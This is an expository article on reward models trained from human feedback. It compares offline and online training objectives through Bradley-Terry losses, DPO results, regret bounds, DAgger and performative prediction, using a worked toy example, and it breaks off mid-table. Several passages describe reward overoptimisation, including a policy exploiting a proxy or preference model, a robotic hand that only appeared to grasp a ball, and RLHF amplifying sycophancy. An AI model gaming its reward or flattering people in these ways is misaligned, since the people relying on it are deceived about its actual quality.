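# Online and offline learning objectives for reward models trained on human feedback

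## What does a reward model learn from human feedback?

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two outputs from an AI system a person would prefer. Developers train one as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first version of ChatGPT. People compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns from these comparisons to score individual responses, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. RLHF suits goals such as tact, which most people can recognise when comparing two answers but which is hard to define with a formula.

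A reward model learns by lowering a loss, which measures how badly its predictions fit human judgements, averaged over many examples. The offline objective averages over a dataset collected once, while the online objective averages over the AI system's outputs as the system changes and people continue to judge them. The choice matters because the kind of responses a language model writes changes during training.

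### The training pipeline

Training begins with a language model that already follows instructions, usually because it was trained to imitate written examples. In reinforcement learning, this model is called a policy, meaning that it gives a probability distribution over responses for any prompt. The developer samples two responses to the same prompt and shows them to a labeller. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation the next day. One response briskly tells the user to practise the slides and stop overthinking, while the other sympathises and suggests a single run-through. The labeller picks one, and the prompt, the two responses and the label make up a comparison.

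Developers then train the reward model on many thousands of comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a whole response instead of predicting the next word. Lambert estimates that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that ChatGPT was modeled on, used roughly 10,000 written examples for the first stage and 100,000 prompts with comparisons for the reward model.

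In the last stage the policy receives another set of prompts, about 100,000 for InstructGPT, and writes its own responses. The reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. No person reads these responses. The policy maximises

average score − β × KL(current policy ‖ starting policy)

where the second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. The KL divergence takes the responses that the current policy writes and averages the logarithm of how much likelier the current policy makes them than the starting policy did. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a sense of the scale: drawing 1,000 responses and keeping the one with the highest score moves the distribution by about 6 nats, and keeping the best of 60,000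 moves it by about 10. The constant β sets the price of each nat. The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect proxy, and a policy free to go anywhere will find responses that the reward model overrates. It limits how far the policy travels and does nothing to correct the scores it meets on the way.

### From comparisons to scores

The link between a comparison and a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives every response a score r and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

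P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

With a gap of 0, the model predicts an even split; with a gap of 1, it predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. The loss on one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice, which is the standard cross-entropy loss for a yes-or-no prediction. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B.

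Suppose that 73 of every 100 labellers prefer A. A reward gap of 1 then gives an average loss of 0.58. A gap of 0 gives 0.69 because it treats the two responses as equally likely to be chosen, and a gap of 2 gives 0.67 because it overestimates how often labellers choose A. The loss therefore pushes the gap towards the value that matches how often people choose A, so the size of the gap reflects how often labellers agree more than how strongly any of them feels. Labellers do sometimes report the strength of their preferences. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes an interface with an eight-point scale, but the developers still reduced the answers to a binary choice before training.

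The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself, and adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A response that wins a comparison was better than the alternative, but both may have been wrong. Labellers also have habits that nobody asked them to apply, such as favouring longer answers or answers that flatter them, and the scores reflect these too.

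A harder problem is that judgements pooled from several people may not fit any single set of scores. Suppose one labeller ranks three responses A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. For this reason, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call Bradley-Terry an unreasonable assumption for data aggregated across raters, though they use it for most of their analysis, as does most of the field. When the formula cannot fit every comparison, the reward model's scores are a compromise that depends on which comparisons appear most often in its training data.

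### What the loss averages over

The full training loss is the average of the single-comparison losses over a sampling distribution, which is the distribution of prompts, responses and labels that the comparisons come from. Someone has to choose this distribution. The loss is computed only from particular people's judgements of particular responses to particular prompts, rather than from a single, fixed human preference.

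According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), OpenAI trained InstructGPT starting from prompts that customers had sent to an earlier GPT-3 model, with up to 200 from each user ID, and hired 40 labellers through Upwork and Scale AI. The limit per user affects the average, because without it a few heavy users could dominate the loss. The weighting of pairs also affects it. Ranking four responses to a prompt yields six pairs, while ranking nine yields 36, so a plain average over pairs would count the second prompt six times as heavily. OpenAI prevented this by dividing each prompt's loss by its number of pairs.

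The online and offline objectives differ most in the choice of responses. Gao and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which longer answers are always better within the training data, so the reward model learns that longer answers are better everywhere. This rule fits the training data, and the error appears only when a policy writes answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. Training on a sample that included some very long responses would have penalised the rule.

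Developers often settle for a fixed sample, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) attributes to the cost and delay of gathering human feedback. According to Lambert, a typical data contract delivers weekly batches over six weeks, a small one costs around $500,000, and vendors book their labellers weeks or months ahead. This schedule makes it hard to get human judgements on responses the model has just produced during training.

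### Three meanings of "online"

Researchers use the word "online" for at least three different arrangements, and a good deal of confusion comes from moving between them.

Online labels are human judgements of a policy's recent responses, collected while the policy is training. The online objective for a reward model requires these labels. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared clips of an agent's behaviour as it learned. With language models, the process is usually slower and happens in rounds, which is called iterated RLHF. In each round, developers collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, refit the reward model and retrain the policy.

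On-policy sampling means that the policy trains on responses it has just written itself, whoever or whatever judges them. It needs no new human input, because a frozen reward model can score a new response in a moment. Standard RLHF therefore samples on-policy while learning from offline labels. Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*, explains why the two come apart so easily in language. A robot has to act in the world to discover what happens next, but when a language model emits a word, what happens next is simply the old text with that word added. Fresh responses cost only computation. Fresh judgements cost human time, and keeping a person in the loop for every response is usually infeasible. (In work on preference data, "on-policy" can be looser still. Lambert notes that it often means only that the responses came from the current family of models.)

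Human feedback can also come from users of a live product. A chatbot may show a thumbs-up button or ask a user to choose between two answers. This data can supply online labels if the developer feeds it back while training continues. If the developer instead logs it for, for example, three months and then fits a reward model once, it is a fixed dataset like any other, though the labellers and prompts differ from those a vendor would provide. Some companies use this data only to evaluate models, not to train them.

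### The dispute over direct preference optimisation

The best-known argument about online and offline training of language models concerns on-policy sampling. It began with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a 2023 method that does without a separate reward model. DPO rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that best balances score against the KL penalty gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). Turned round, this means that the score can be read off the policy:

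r = β × log(current probability / starting probability) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the fixed comparisons, without sampling. It is simpler than RLHF and takes less compute, but the question was whether it had any drawbacks.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training using the same preference data and loss function, varying only the source of the responses. On four public datasets, policies trained on their own responses generally did better at equal KL divergence and reached a higher peak, as judged by a large preference model used in place of human judges. The advantage was clear on summarisation and helpfulness and smaller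 on the other two datasets. Wider data coverage did not explain the advantage. When the team saved the online run's data, shuffled it and trained offline on it, most of the gap remained on three of the four datasets.

This is odd, since sampling from a policy adds no information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues proved that the two routes have the same solutions under ideal conditions, above all that the reward model and policy can express the same set of scoring functions. Yet their own experiments also showed the gap. In the later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against human-written ones. Offline DPO won 49.7% of the time. Versions that sampled 25 summaries per post and used a reward model to pick the best and worst for DPO won between 56.1% and 59.3% of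 the time, with no further human labels. The team favours the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model needs less data to judge well than a policy needs to write well, and the reward model can then be used to train the policy. They tested this with two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge, and the advantage shrank to 1.3 points. This is decent support for the explanation, but it comes from small models and essentially one task.

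Later results mostly favor online training too. In image generation, *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) reports win rates 3 to 19 points higher for online than for offline DPO across all five of its metrics. Other evidence suggests that this advantage should not be overstated. Lambert describes DPO as only slightly behind in such comparisons, and points out that two 2025 open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, trained on pairs in which a large outside model wrote the chosen response and a small one wrote the rejected response. Under that approach, the contrast between the two responses matters more than which model wrote them.

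These results don't show how to train a reward model, because the approach that performed better in these experiments used a reward model fitted only once, to old labels.

| Method | New human labels during training | Policy samples its own responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | No | No |
| RLHF with a frozen reward model | No | Yes |
| Online DPO with a frozen reward model | No | Yes |
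| Iterated RLHF | Yes, in rounds | Yes |

Online DPO removes distribution shift for the policy, which trains on its own current responses, but not for the reward model that ranks those responses, because the reward model's training data stays fixed while the policy changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of distribution shift among the benefits of online DPO, which is true only for the policy. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) concludes that online DPO with an annotator model trained on fixed human labels may do worse than it could unless that model keeps up with the policy.

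### Simulating the labellers

Testing this with people is expensive because measuring how quality changes during training takes many human judgements at every stage, and detecting small differences takes even more. Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of human labellers.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project as a "gold" model, whose scores are treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses written by the policy, always preferring the response it scored higher. These synthetic comparisons were used to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and the policy was then optimised against a proxy without access to the gold scores. The experimenters could score the policy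 with the gold model at any point, which let them observe overoptimisation, in which the proxy's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

Gao and colleagues also tested the KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting policy, a stronger penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score, which depended only on that distance. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

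The simulation leaves out some of what makes human feedback difficult. The gold labels are perfectly consistent and come from a single source, whereas people make mistakes and disagree with one another. The simulation also omits the gap between what labellers choose and what they want, which Gao and colleagues regard as the main limitation of their work. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model cannot reveal such an error because its labels are correct by definition.

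Gold and proxy models are similar networks with similar training, so they may also make the same mistakes, and the proxy will then look more reliable than it would if it were compared with human judgments. This matters most in experiments that use fresh labels, because the gold model was fitted to a fixed set of human comparisons but labels responses far outside that set, with no person checking it. These experiments can show how well new labels help a proxy follow the gold model, but people might have judged the same responses differently.

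## What does each objective ask the reward model to minimise?

Researchers must choose which comparisons the loss averages over, whether people or a gold reward model provide the labels. The offline objective has one standard definition. The online objective can mean the loss on the current policy's responses, the loss added up over all rounds of training, or the loss on the responses that the reward model itself leads the policy to write. Even with unlimited data, the reward model that minimises the loss can differ between these definitions.

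A small example shows how the objectives differ. Suppose that every response has length 1, 2 or 3, and that length 2 has a true reward of 1 while the other lengths have a true reward of 0. People choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so they pick length 2 over either alternative 73% of the time. The reward model scores each response as w × length, where w is its only adjustable number. Longer responses score higher if w is positive and lower if it is negative, so no value of w scores length 2 above both alternatives. The model is therefore misspecified, meaning that its class does not contain the true preference function. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) assumes that real reward models are generally misspecified too.

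### Loss under the starting policy

The offline objective is

L₀(w) = E[ℓ(w; z)], with z drawn from D₀

Here z is a comparison, ℓ(w; z) is the Bradley-Terry loss on it, E means the average, and D₀ is the sampling distribution when the starting policy writes the responses. Nobody can compute this average exactly, because D₀ covers every comparison that the starting policy and the labellers might produce. Developers instead minimise the average over the N comparisons they have:

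(1/N) × [ℓ(w; z₁) + ℓ(w; z₂) + … + ℓ(w; z_N)]

This approaches L₀(w) as N grows. A larger dataset brings the reward model closer to the best fit for the starting policy's responses, which may not be the best fit for the responses of other policies.

Suppose the starting policy in the example writes only lengths 1 and 2. The example leaves out pairs of equal length because they always get equal scores and carry no information about w. People prefer the longer response 73% of the time, and the best w is 1, which reproduces that figure exactly and gives a loss of 0.582 nats. No reward model of any size could do better on these comparisons, because the remaining loss comes from disagreement in the labels. The loss on an ordinary held-out test set from the same source would also be about 0.582, so testing this way would not show that the length rule fails elsewhere.

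### Loss under the current policy

After t updates the policy writes different responses, and the loss that matters for the next update is

L_t(w) = E[ℓ(w; z)], with z drawn from D_t

where D_t is the distribution of comparisons that people would produce if they judged the current policy's responses. The prompts and the labellers are the same as before.

Training the policy on scores from the reward model with w = 1 makes long responses more likely, and eventually the policy writes responses of lengths 2 and 3. People now prefer the shorter response 73% of the time, but the reward model predicts that they prefer the longer one 73% of the time. Its loss is 1.044 nats, compared with 0.693 for a model that gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. The best w for these comparisons is −1, which brings the loss back to 0.582.

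More comparisons from the starting policy would not have helped. Ackermann and colleagues point out that as such data grows, the fitted reward model converges to the minimiser of L₀, whereas the policy update needs the minimiser of L_t. The two losses are guaranteed to be equal only while the current policy equals the starting policy, which is typically only at the first update. Statisticians call such a fit inconsistent because its error does not shrink to zero as the data grows. The size of the error depends on misspecification and on coverage, meaning how well the old data represents the new responses.

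Real policies change gradually, and the best w changes with each update. If a tenth of the comparisons are between lengths 2 and 3 and the rest are between lengths 1 and 2, the best w is 0.78. It falls to 0.47 at a quarter and to 0 at a half. When w is 0, every response gets the same score, the loss is 0.693, and the policy has nothing to learn from. Tracking the best w exactly would take fresh labels and a new fit after every policy update. Iterated RLHF needs fewer labels and fits because it refits the reward model only periodically, as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

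Suppose the developer then refits on only the latest comparisons and sets no KL penalty, so that the policy maximises the score. With w = 1, the policy writes long responses, and refitting on the comparisons between lengths 2 and 3 gives w = −1. The policy then writes short responses, refitting on the comparisons between lengths 1 and 2 gives w = 1, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Each reward model is the best possible fit to the comparisons it was trained on, but does worse than chance on the comparisons its own policy then produces.

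### Loss over all rounds

The alternation is easier to judge over a whole training run than in any one round. In round t the developer trains the policy on the reward model w_t, collects comparisons of the new responses, measures the loss of w_t on them and then fits w_{t+1}. The total after T rounds is

L₁(w₁) + L₂(w₂) + … + L_T(w_T)

A high total can come from bad choices of w or from rounds that no reward model in the class could have predicted well. Regret allows for the difficulty of the rounds by subtracting the total loss of the best single w, chosen with hindsight:

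Regret_T = Σ L_t(w_t) − min over w of Σ L_t(w)

A learning method is called no-regret if Regret_T / T goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows. The alternating reward model does not meet this definition. Its loss is 1.044 nats in every round, while the loss with w = 0 would have been 0.693, so regret grows by 0.351 nats per round and reaches 35 nats after 100 rounds.

Fitting all the comparisons collected so far works much better. Researchers in online learning call this rule follow-the-leader, because the learner always picks the choice with the lowest total loss so far. The table gives the first five rounds for both rules, starting from a reward model fitted to one batch from the starting policy. It assumes very large batches of equal size, and that when w is exactly 0 the policy writes as it did at the start, because a flat score leaves the starting policy unchanged.

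| Round | w, latest data only | Loss | w, all data so far | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.044 | 1 | 1.044 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.044 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.044 | 0.31 | 0.777 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.044 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.044 | 0.19 | 0.740 |

With all the data, w approaches 0 and the regret after 100 rounds is about 0.8 nats. Keeping old data can steady the process, as in this example, because each new batch changes the fit less than the one before.

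The same idea has a history in robotics. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied learners that copy an expert's actions. A learner trained only on the expert's behaviour may make a small mistake, reach a situation the expert never met, and then make more mistakes. If it errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, the number of errors over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε. Their algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), lets the learner act and asks the expert for the right action in each situation the learner reached. It then adds the answers to all the earlier data and retrains the learner.

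One test of DAgger used a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. A driver trained by supervised learning on a human expert's laps did not improve with more laps, because they were all much alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about one lap of data per round, the driver never fell off. The supervised driver's problem resembles the offline objective's, in that extra data from the wrong distribution added almost nothing.

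The guarantee for DAgger says that some policy in the sequence has a loss, on the situations that it itself reaches, no higher than

(loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight) + (average regret)

plus a term that vanishes if the expert's share of control during data collection fades out. The proof needs expert labels on the situations the learner reaches, a bounded loss, and a method with no regret. Follow-the-leader has no regret when the loss is strongly convex, which means that its curve bends upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. The guarantee also holds for a policy picked at random from the sequence. It does not hold for the last one, which is the one a developer would normally keep.

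For reward models, the labellers correspond to the expert and the comparisons to the situations. However, the Bradley-Terry loss is a log loss, and Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that log loss is not strongly convex on each single example unless the developer adds a regulariser, a penalty on large parameter values. A single comparison constrains the parameters in one direction and leaves the others free. The three-length example has only one parameter, w, so limiting it to a fixed range is enough for strong convexity. For linear models with many parameters, a more elaborate method, the online Newton step, keeps total regret to the order of log T without strong convexity. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so none of these bounds applies to a full reward model.

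Low regret also doesn't guarantee a good reward model. The best fixed w in the example is 0, with which the reward model cannot tell any two responses apart. Ross and colleagues could infer good behaviour from low loss because their learner's predictions were its actions. A reward model's predictions only guide another model, and in this example every nonzero w guides that model away from length 2.

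*Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) uses a stricter measure, dynamic regret, which compares each round's choice with the best choice for that round. Fitting all the data in the three-length example gives a dynamic regret of about 12 nats after 100 rounds, compared with 0.8 for ordinary regret. Nearly all of the difference arises because no single w suits both kinds of comparison. For DAgger, average dynamic regret goes to zero if a stability constant is below 1. According to *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018), which studied a related algorithm, the last policy also converges in that case. Above 1, the sequence of policies can diverge even though the learner keeps all its data. This happens when small changes to the policy greatly change the situations it meets. The three-length example avoids this because a preference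 for length produces data against length. If a high w produced data that favoured a still higher one, w might keep rising even if the rounds were pooled.

### Loss under the distribution that the reward model creates

Regret treats each round's comparisons as given and asks how well the reward model predicted them. But the comparisons depend on the reward model, since the policy learned from its scores. A developer could take this into account when choosing w and minimise

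PR(w) = E[ℓ(w; z)], with z drawn from D(w)

where D(w) is the distribution of comparisons that results from training a policy on w. In this formula w appears twice, once in the predictions and once in the data used to test them.

This is the central quantity in performative prediction, a framework that Perdomo et al. (2020) proposed for predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service whose forecast of an empty road draws drivers onto it. The function D, which maps a model to the data that results from using it, is called the distribution map, and PR is called the performative risk. The basic framework assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, regardless of which models were used before. For reward models, this means restarting the policy from the same point in every round.

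Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two kinds of solution. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that it brings about:

w_S minimises E[ℓ(w; z)] over w, with z drawn from D(w_S)

A model is performatively stable if refitting it on the data that results from its deployment leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data its own deployment would produce. Stable points have been compared to echo chambers because the data there never contradicts the model, even though another model may have lower loss.

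The three-length example with no KL penalty has no stable point. Positive values of w lead to data that favours w = −1, and negative values lead to data that favours w = 1. At w = 0 the policy writes short responses, which also favour w = 1. The optimum is w = 0, since every other value has a performative risk above 0.693, but a developer who starts there would move away at the first refit on the latest data.

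With a KL penalty, the comparisons change gradually as the reward model changes. Suppose that each comparison sets a length-2 response against one of length 1 or 3, and that under the starting policy the other response has length 3 one time in ten. By the formula behind DPO, training then multiplies the odds of length 3 against length 1 by exp(2w/β). With β = 1, repeated refitting on the latest data gives w = 0.78, then 0.29, 0.64, 0.40 and 0.57, and settles at 0.50, a stable point with a loss of 0.662. With β = 0.4, a stable point still exists at w = 0.30, but refitting moves away from it and ends up alternating between 1.00 and −0.87, because the weaker penalty makes the comparisons respond more sharply to the reward model.

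Perdomo and colleagues' convergence theorem expresses the same condition in general terms. Retraining converges to a unique stable point if the loss is strongly convex in the parameters, if its gradient changes smoothly with the data, and if

(sensitivity of the data to the model) × (smoothness constant) / (strong convexity constant) < 1

Sensitivity here is the largest distance the data distribution can move per unit change in the parameters. If any one of the three conditions does not hold, convergence can fail.

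Even when retraining converges, it may miss the optimum. In the example with β = 1, lowering w from 0.50 to 0.37 reduces the performative risk from 0.662 to 0.657. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split such a change into learning and steering. Learning is the effect on current data. Here it raises the loss by 0.002 nats, because the model with w = 0.37 fits the comparisons from the stable point slightly worse. Steering is the effect of changing the data. Here it lowers the loss by 0.008 nats, because a weaker reward for length leads the policy to write fewer length-3 responses, which makes the length rule right more often. Retraining never finds this improvement because each step holds the comparisons fixed.

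Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, write the self-induced loss for RLHF explicitly. Their formulation has two levels: the lower one finds the best policy for a given reward model, and the upper one adjusts the reward model to predict people's judgements of that policy's behaviour. The gradient of the upper level has an extra term:

E[∇ℓ(w; z)] + E[ℓ(w; z) × ∇ log p_w(z)]

Here p_w(z) is the probability of comparison z after training on w. The first term improves predictions on fixed comparisons, as ordinary reward model training does. The second term changes which comparisons occur. Computing it requires knowing how the best policy would shift if the reward model changed slightly, which involves second derivatives of the policy's objective. On simulated robotics tasks, the method needed up to 63% fewer samples.

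Chakraborty and colleagues say that leaving out this dependence gives an incorrect objective. They are right if the goal is low performative risk, but that is a doubtful goal. The second term, the steering term, lowers the loss by making comparisons easier to predict, whether or not the responses improve. The lowest possible average loss is 0.693 nats when people split evenly between two responses, and 0.056 when 99% of them prefer the same one. If a reward model led the policy to write gibberish half the time, many comparisons would pair gibberish with a readable response, and nearly everyone would prefer the readable one. Steering could also act on the people who give the feedback, if the policy's responses change their preferences.

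The optimum is also much harder to find than a stable point. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that checking stability takes one model and its own data: collect the data, refit, and see whether the fit improves. Checking optimality means comparing the model with every alternative on the data that each alternative would cause, and most of that data does not exist. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, define a form of regret for this purpose:

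Σ [PR(w_t) − min over w of PR(w)]

A method that converges to a stable point with loss above the optimum incurs that extra loss every round, about 0.005 nats in the example with β = 1. The paper's algorithm explores instead. After each deployment, it can compute how any other model would do on the new data, and it uses a bound on how fast the data can shift to rule out regions of the parameter space. The number of trials can still grow very quickly with the number of parameters.

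### Stabilising the loop with few deployments

When no stable model exists, a random mixture of models can still be approximately stable. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo prove that any no-regret method produces such a mixture, however the data responds to the models. For each deployment, the mixture picks one of the models from the T rounds uniformly at random. On the data these deployments produce, no single model's average loss is more than Regret_T / T below the mixture's. The proof works because a no-regret bound holds even if an opponent chooses each round's loss after seeing the learner's model, so it also holds when the loss changes because the data responds to the model.

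In the three-length example without a KL penalty, a developer could choose between w = 0.1 and w = −0.1 with equal probability. Together, the two resulting policies would produce equal numbers of both kinds of comparison. The mixture's average loss is 0.717, which is 0.024 nats above the 0.693 of the best single alternative, w = 0. Moving both values closer to 0 shrinks this gap but never eliminates it. At exactly 0, the policy returns to short responses, and w = 1 fits better than w = 0 by 0.111 nats.

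The drawback is the number of deployments, each of which, for a reward model, means training a policy, sampling its responses and having people compare them. For a general convex loss, online gradient descent needs on the order of 1/ε² deployments to reduce the gap to ε, or 10,000 for a gap of 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number of deployments to roughly d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of adjustable parameters. For ε = 0.01, log(1/ε) is 4.6. Their procedure deploys one model at a time and estimates the average gradient of the loss on the data that comes back. The gradient shows which side of the deployed model any better alternative must lie on, so the procedure discards the other side. After enough cuts, almost no alternatives remain, and a calculation that needs no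 further data finds each deployed model's weight in the mixture. The result makes no assumption about how the data responds. They also prove that, for small ε, no method can succeed with substantially fewer deployments in the worst case.

If the data changes little enough with the model to meet the conditions of the older convergence theorem, the developer can replace the mixture with a single model that averages its parameters, and that model is also stable. The coin toss in the example does not meet those conditions. Its parameters average to w = 0, where the policy's behaviour jumps.

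For reward models the result is so far mainly theoretical, because it requires on the order of d × log(1/ε) deployments. A few would be enough for the one-parameter example, but a model with billions of parameters would need too many to be practical. A developer could make the loss convex by freezing the language model and fitting only the last layer, but that layer may still have thousands of parameters, and each would add several rounds of labelling. Training the whole network makes the loss non-convex, and Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss for which every possible mixture has a gap of at least 1/4.

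## When do the two objectives have the same solution?

In the three-length example, comparisons from the starting policy gave w = 1 and comparisons from the later policy gave w = −1, however much data the developer collected. The two objectives don't always disagree like this. They have the same solution when four conditions hold:

- The model class contains the true preference function, which statisticians call realisability.
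- The old comparisons cover the responses that the new policy writes.
- People judge by the same rule in both sets of comparisons.
- There are enough comparisons to make sampling error small.

Every sampling distribution then leads to the same reward differences between responses. To see why, take one pair of responses, and let p be the share of people who prefer A and q the share that the reward model predicts. The expected loss on this pair is

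H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the labels, the loss from disagreement that no model can reduce. The KL term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The full loss is an average of such terms, weighted by the sampling distribution. If one reward function brings every KL term to zero, no other function can have a lower loss, whatever the weights. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give this proof for any class of reward functions, including neural networks, as long as people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula.

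In the three-length example, adding a squared term to the score is enough to meet the realisability condition. If the score is a × length + b × length², then a = 4 and b = −1 give lengths 1, 2 and 3 scores of 3, 4 and 3, which are the true rewards plus a constant. A dataset with 90% of its comparisons between lengths 1 and 2 gives the same a and b as one with 90% between lengths 2 and 3.

The data can leave out some pairs as long as the comparisons link all the responses into one connected network. If people compare A with B and B with C, for example, the formula sets the gap between A and C to the sum of the other two gaps.

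### When the model cannot represent the preferences

Without the squared term, no w brings every KL term to zero. Lowering the error on one pair raises it on another, and the sampling distribution determines how much weight each error gets. Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed this problem in 2000 as covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the rule that labels them does not. An ordinary fit to old data still converges to the right parameters if the model class contains the true rule. Otherwise, it converges to the best approximation for the old inputs, which is generally not the best one for the new inputs.

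Ackermann and colleagues trace the lasting error of a reward model fitted to old data to this kind of shift. In the example, the error raises the loss on the later comparisons by 1.044 − 0.582 = 0.462 nats. It also affects the policy. Unlimited old data would produce the parameters θ°, while θ* are the parameters that best fit the current policy's responses. A policy update based on θ° generally points in a different direction from one based on θ*, even if the developer samples an unlimited number of responses.

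The argument shows that the old fit is wrong for the new policy, but θ* may still be a poor reward model. Ackermann and colleagues compare the two resulting policies by their scores under θ*, which is only the best approximation in the class. In the three-length example, θ* is w = −1, which favors the shortest responses, even though their true reward is 0, the same as that of the longest. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that correcting the reward model this way does not necessarily lead to an optimal policy.

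### When no set of scores fits

A reward model can also be misspecified because people's preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and a larger network cannot fix that. In the earlier cycle, two thirds of labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Even if the reward model can give each response any score and the dataset contains unlimited comparisons of all three pairs, the best scores depend on how often the policy writes each response. If it writes A, B and C equally often, the best fit gives them equal scores. If half the responses are A and a quarter each are B and C, the best scores are 0.17 for C, 0 for A and −0.17 for B, because C usually beats the most common response. A policy trained to maximise these scores writes C more often. Once C is the most common response, B scores highest, and once B is the most common, A does.

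Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove the general result behind this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the responses in the data, so each score depends on what else the policy was writing. Whenever the Bradley-Terry formula cannot fit the preferences exactly, some other distribution over the same responses gives different scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that an inexact fit can even reverse the ranking of two groups. In its four-response example, one group is preferred on average in comparisons between the groups, but the best-fitting scores give that group the lower mean.

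Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, a network that reads both responses and outputs the probability that a person prefers one to the other. It can represent cyclic preferences. They also claim that it depends much less on its training data than a reward model does. The best prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer one response to the other, which doesn't depend on how the developer chose the pair. A developer could therefore keep the preference model between rounds of iterated RLHF and update it with new comparisons, but would have to retrain a reward model from scratch.

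The claim that a learned preference model does not depend on how the training pairs were sampled is correct if the network can represent any preference and has unlimited data on every pair. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence returns with an approximate model or a finite dataset. But a scalar reward model is also independent of the sampling whenever the Bradley-Terry formula holds and the model class contains the true scores. Using a preference model removes one source of misspecification but makes it harder to cover the necessary comparisons with data. For 1,000 responses, a scalar reward model is determined by 999 score gaps, while an unrestricted preference model must fit 499,500 pairs. In the reward model, the gap between lengths 1 and 3 follows from the other two gaps. An unrestricted preference model needs data on that pair, or must rely on whatever similarities the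 network has learned.

The experiments do not settle whether this claim about the shift to a new policy's responses is true. On a summarisation task with 92,820 training comparisons, the preference model agreed with people on about 78% of test comparisons and a reward model of the same size on about 76%, but the test did not involve such a shift. Another result suggests that a preference model also becomes less reliable away from its training data. Munos and colleagues trained one policy to write summaries that the preference model would prefer to the starting policy's. A much larger language model, acting as judge, preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting policy's 94% of the time, but it preferred an ordinary RLHF policy's summaries to the trained policy's 85% of the time. Munos and colleagues suspect that the trained policy had exploited the preference model.

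### When the old data leaves the answer open

Now suppose that the reward model has the squared term but the starting policy writes only responses of lengths 1 and 2. Comparisons between these responses determine only the difference in reward between the two lengths, which requires a + 3b = 1. Infinitely many pairs of a and b satisfy this equation, and they all have the minimum loss of 0.582 on the old data.

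| a | b | Gap, length 2 over 1 | Gap, length 3 over 2 | Predicted share preferring 3 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 27% |
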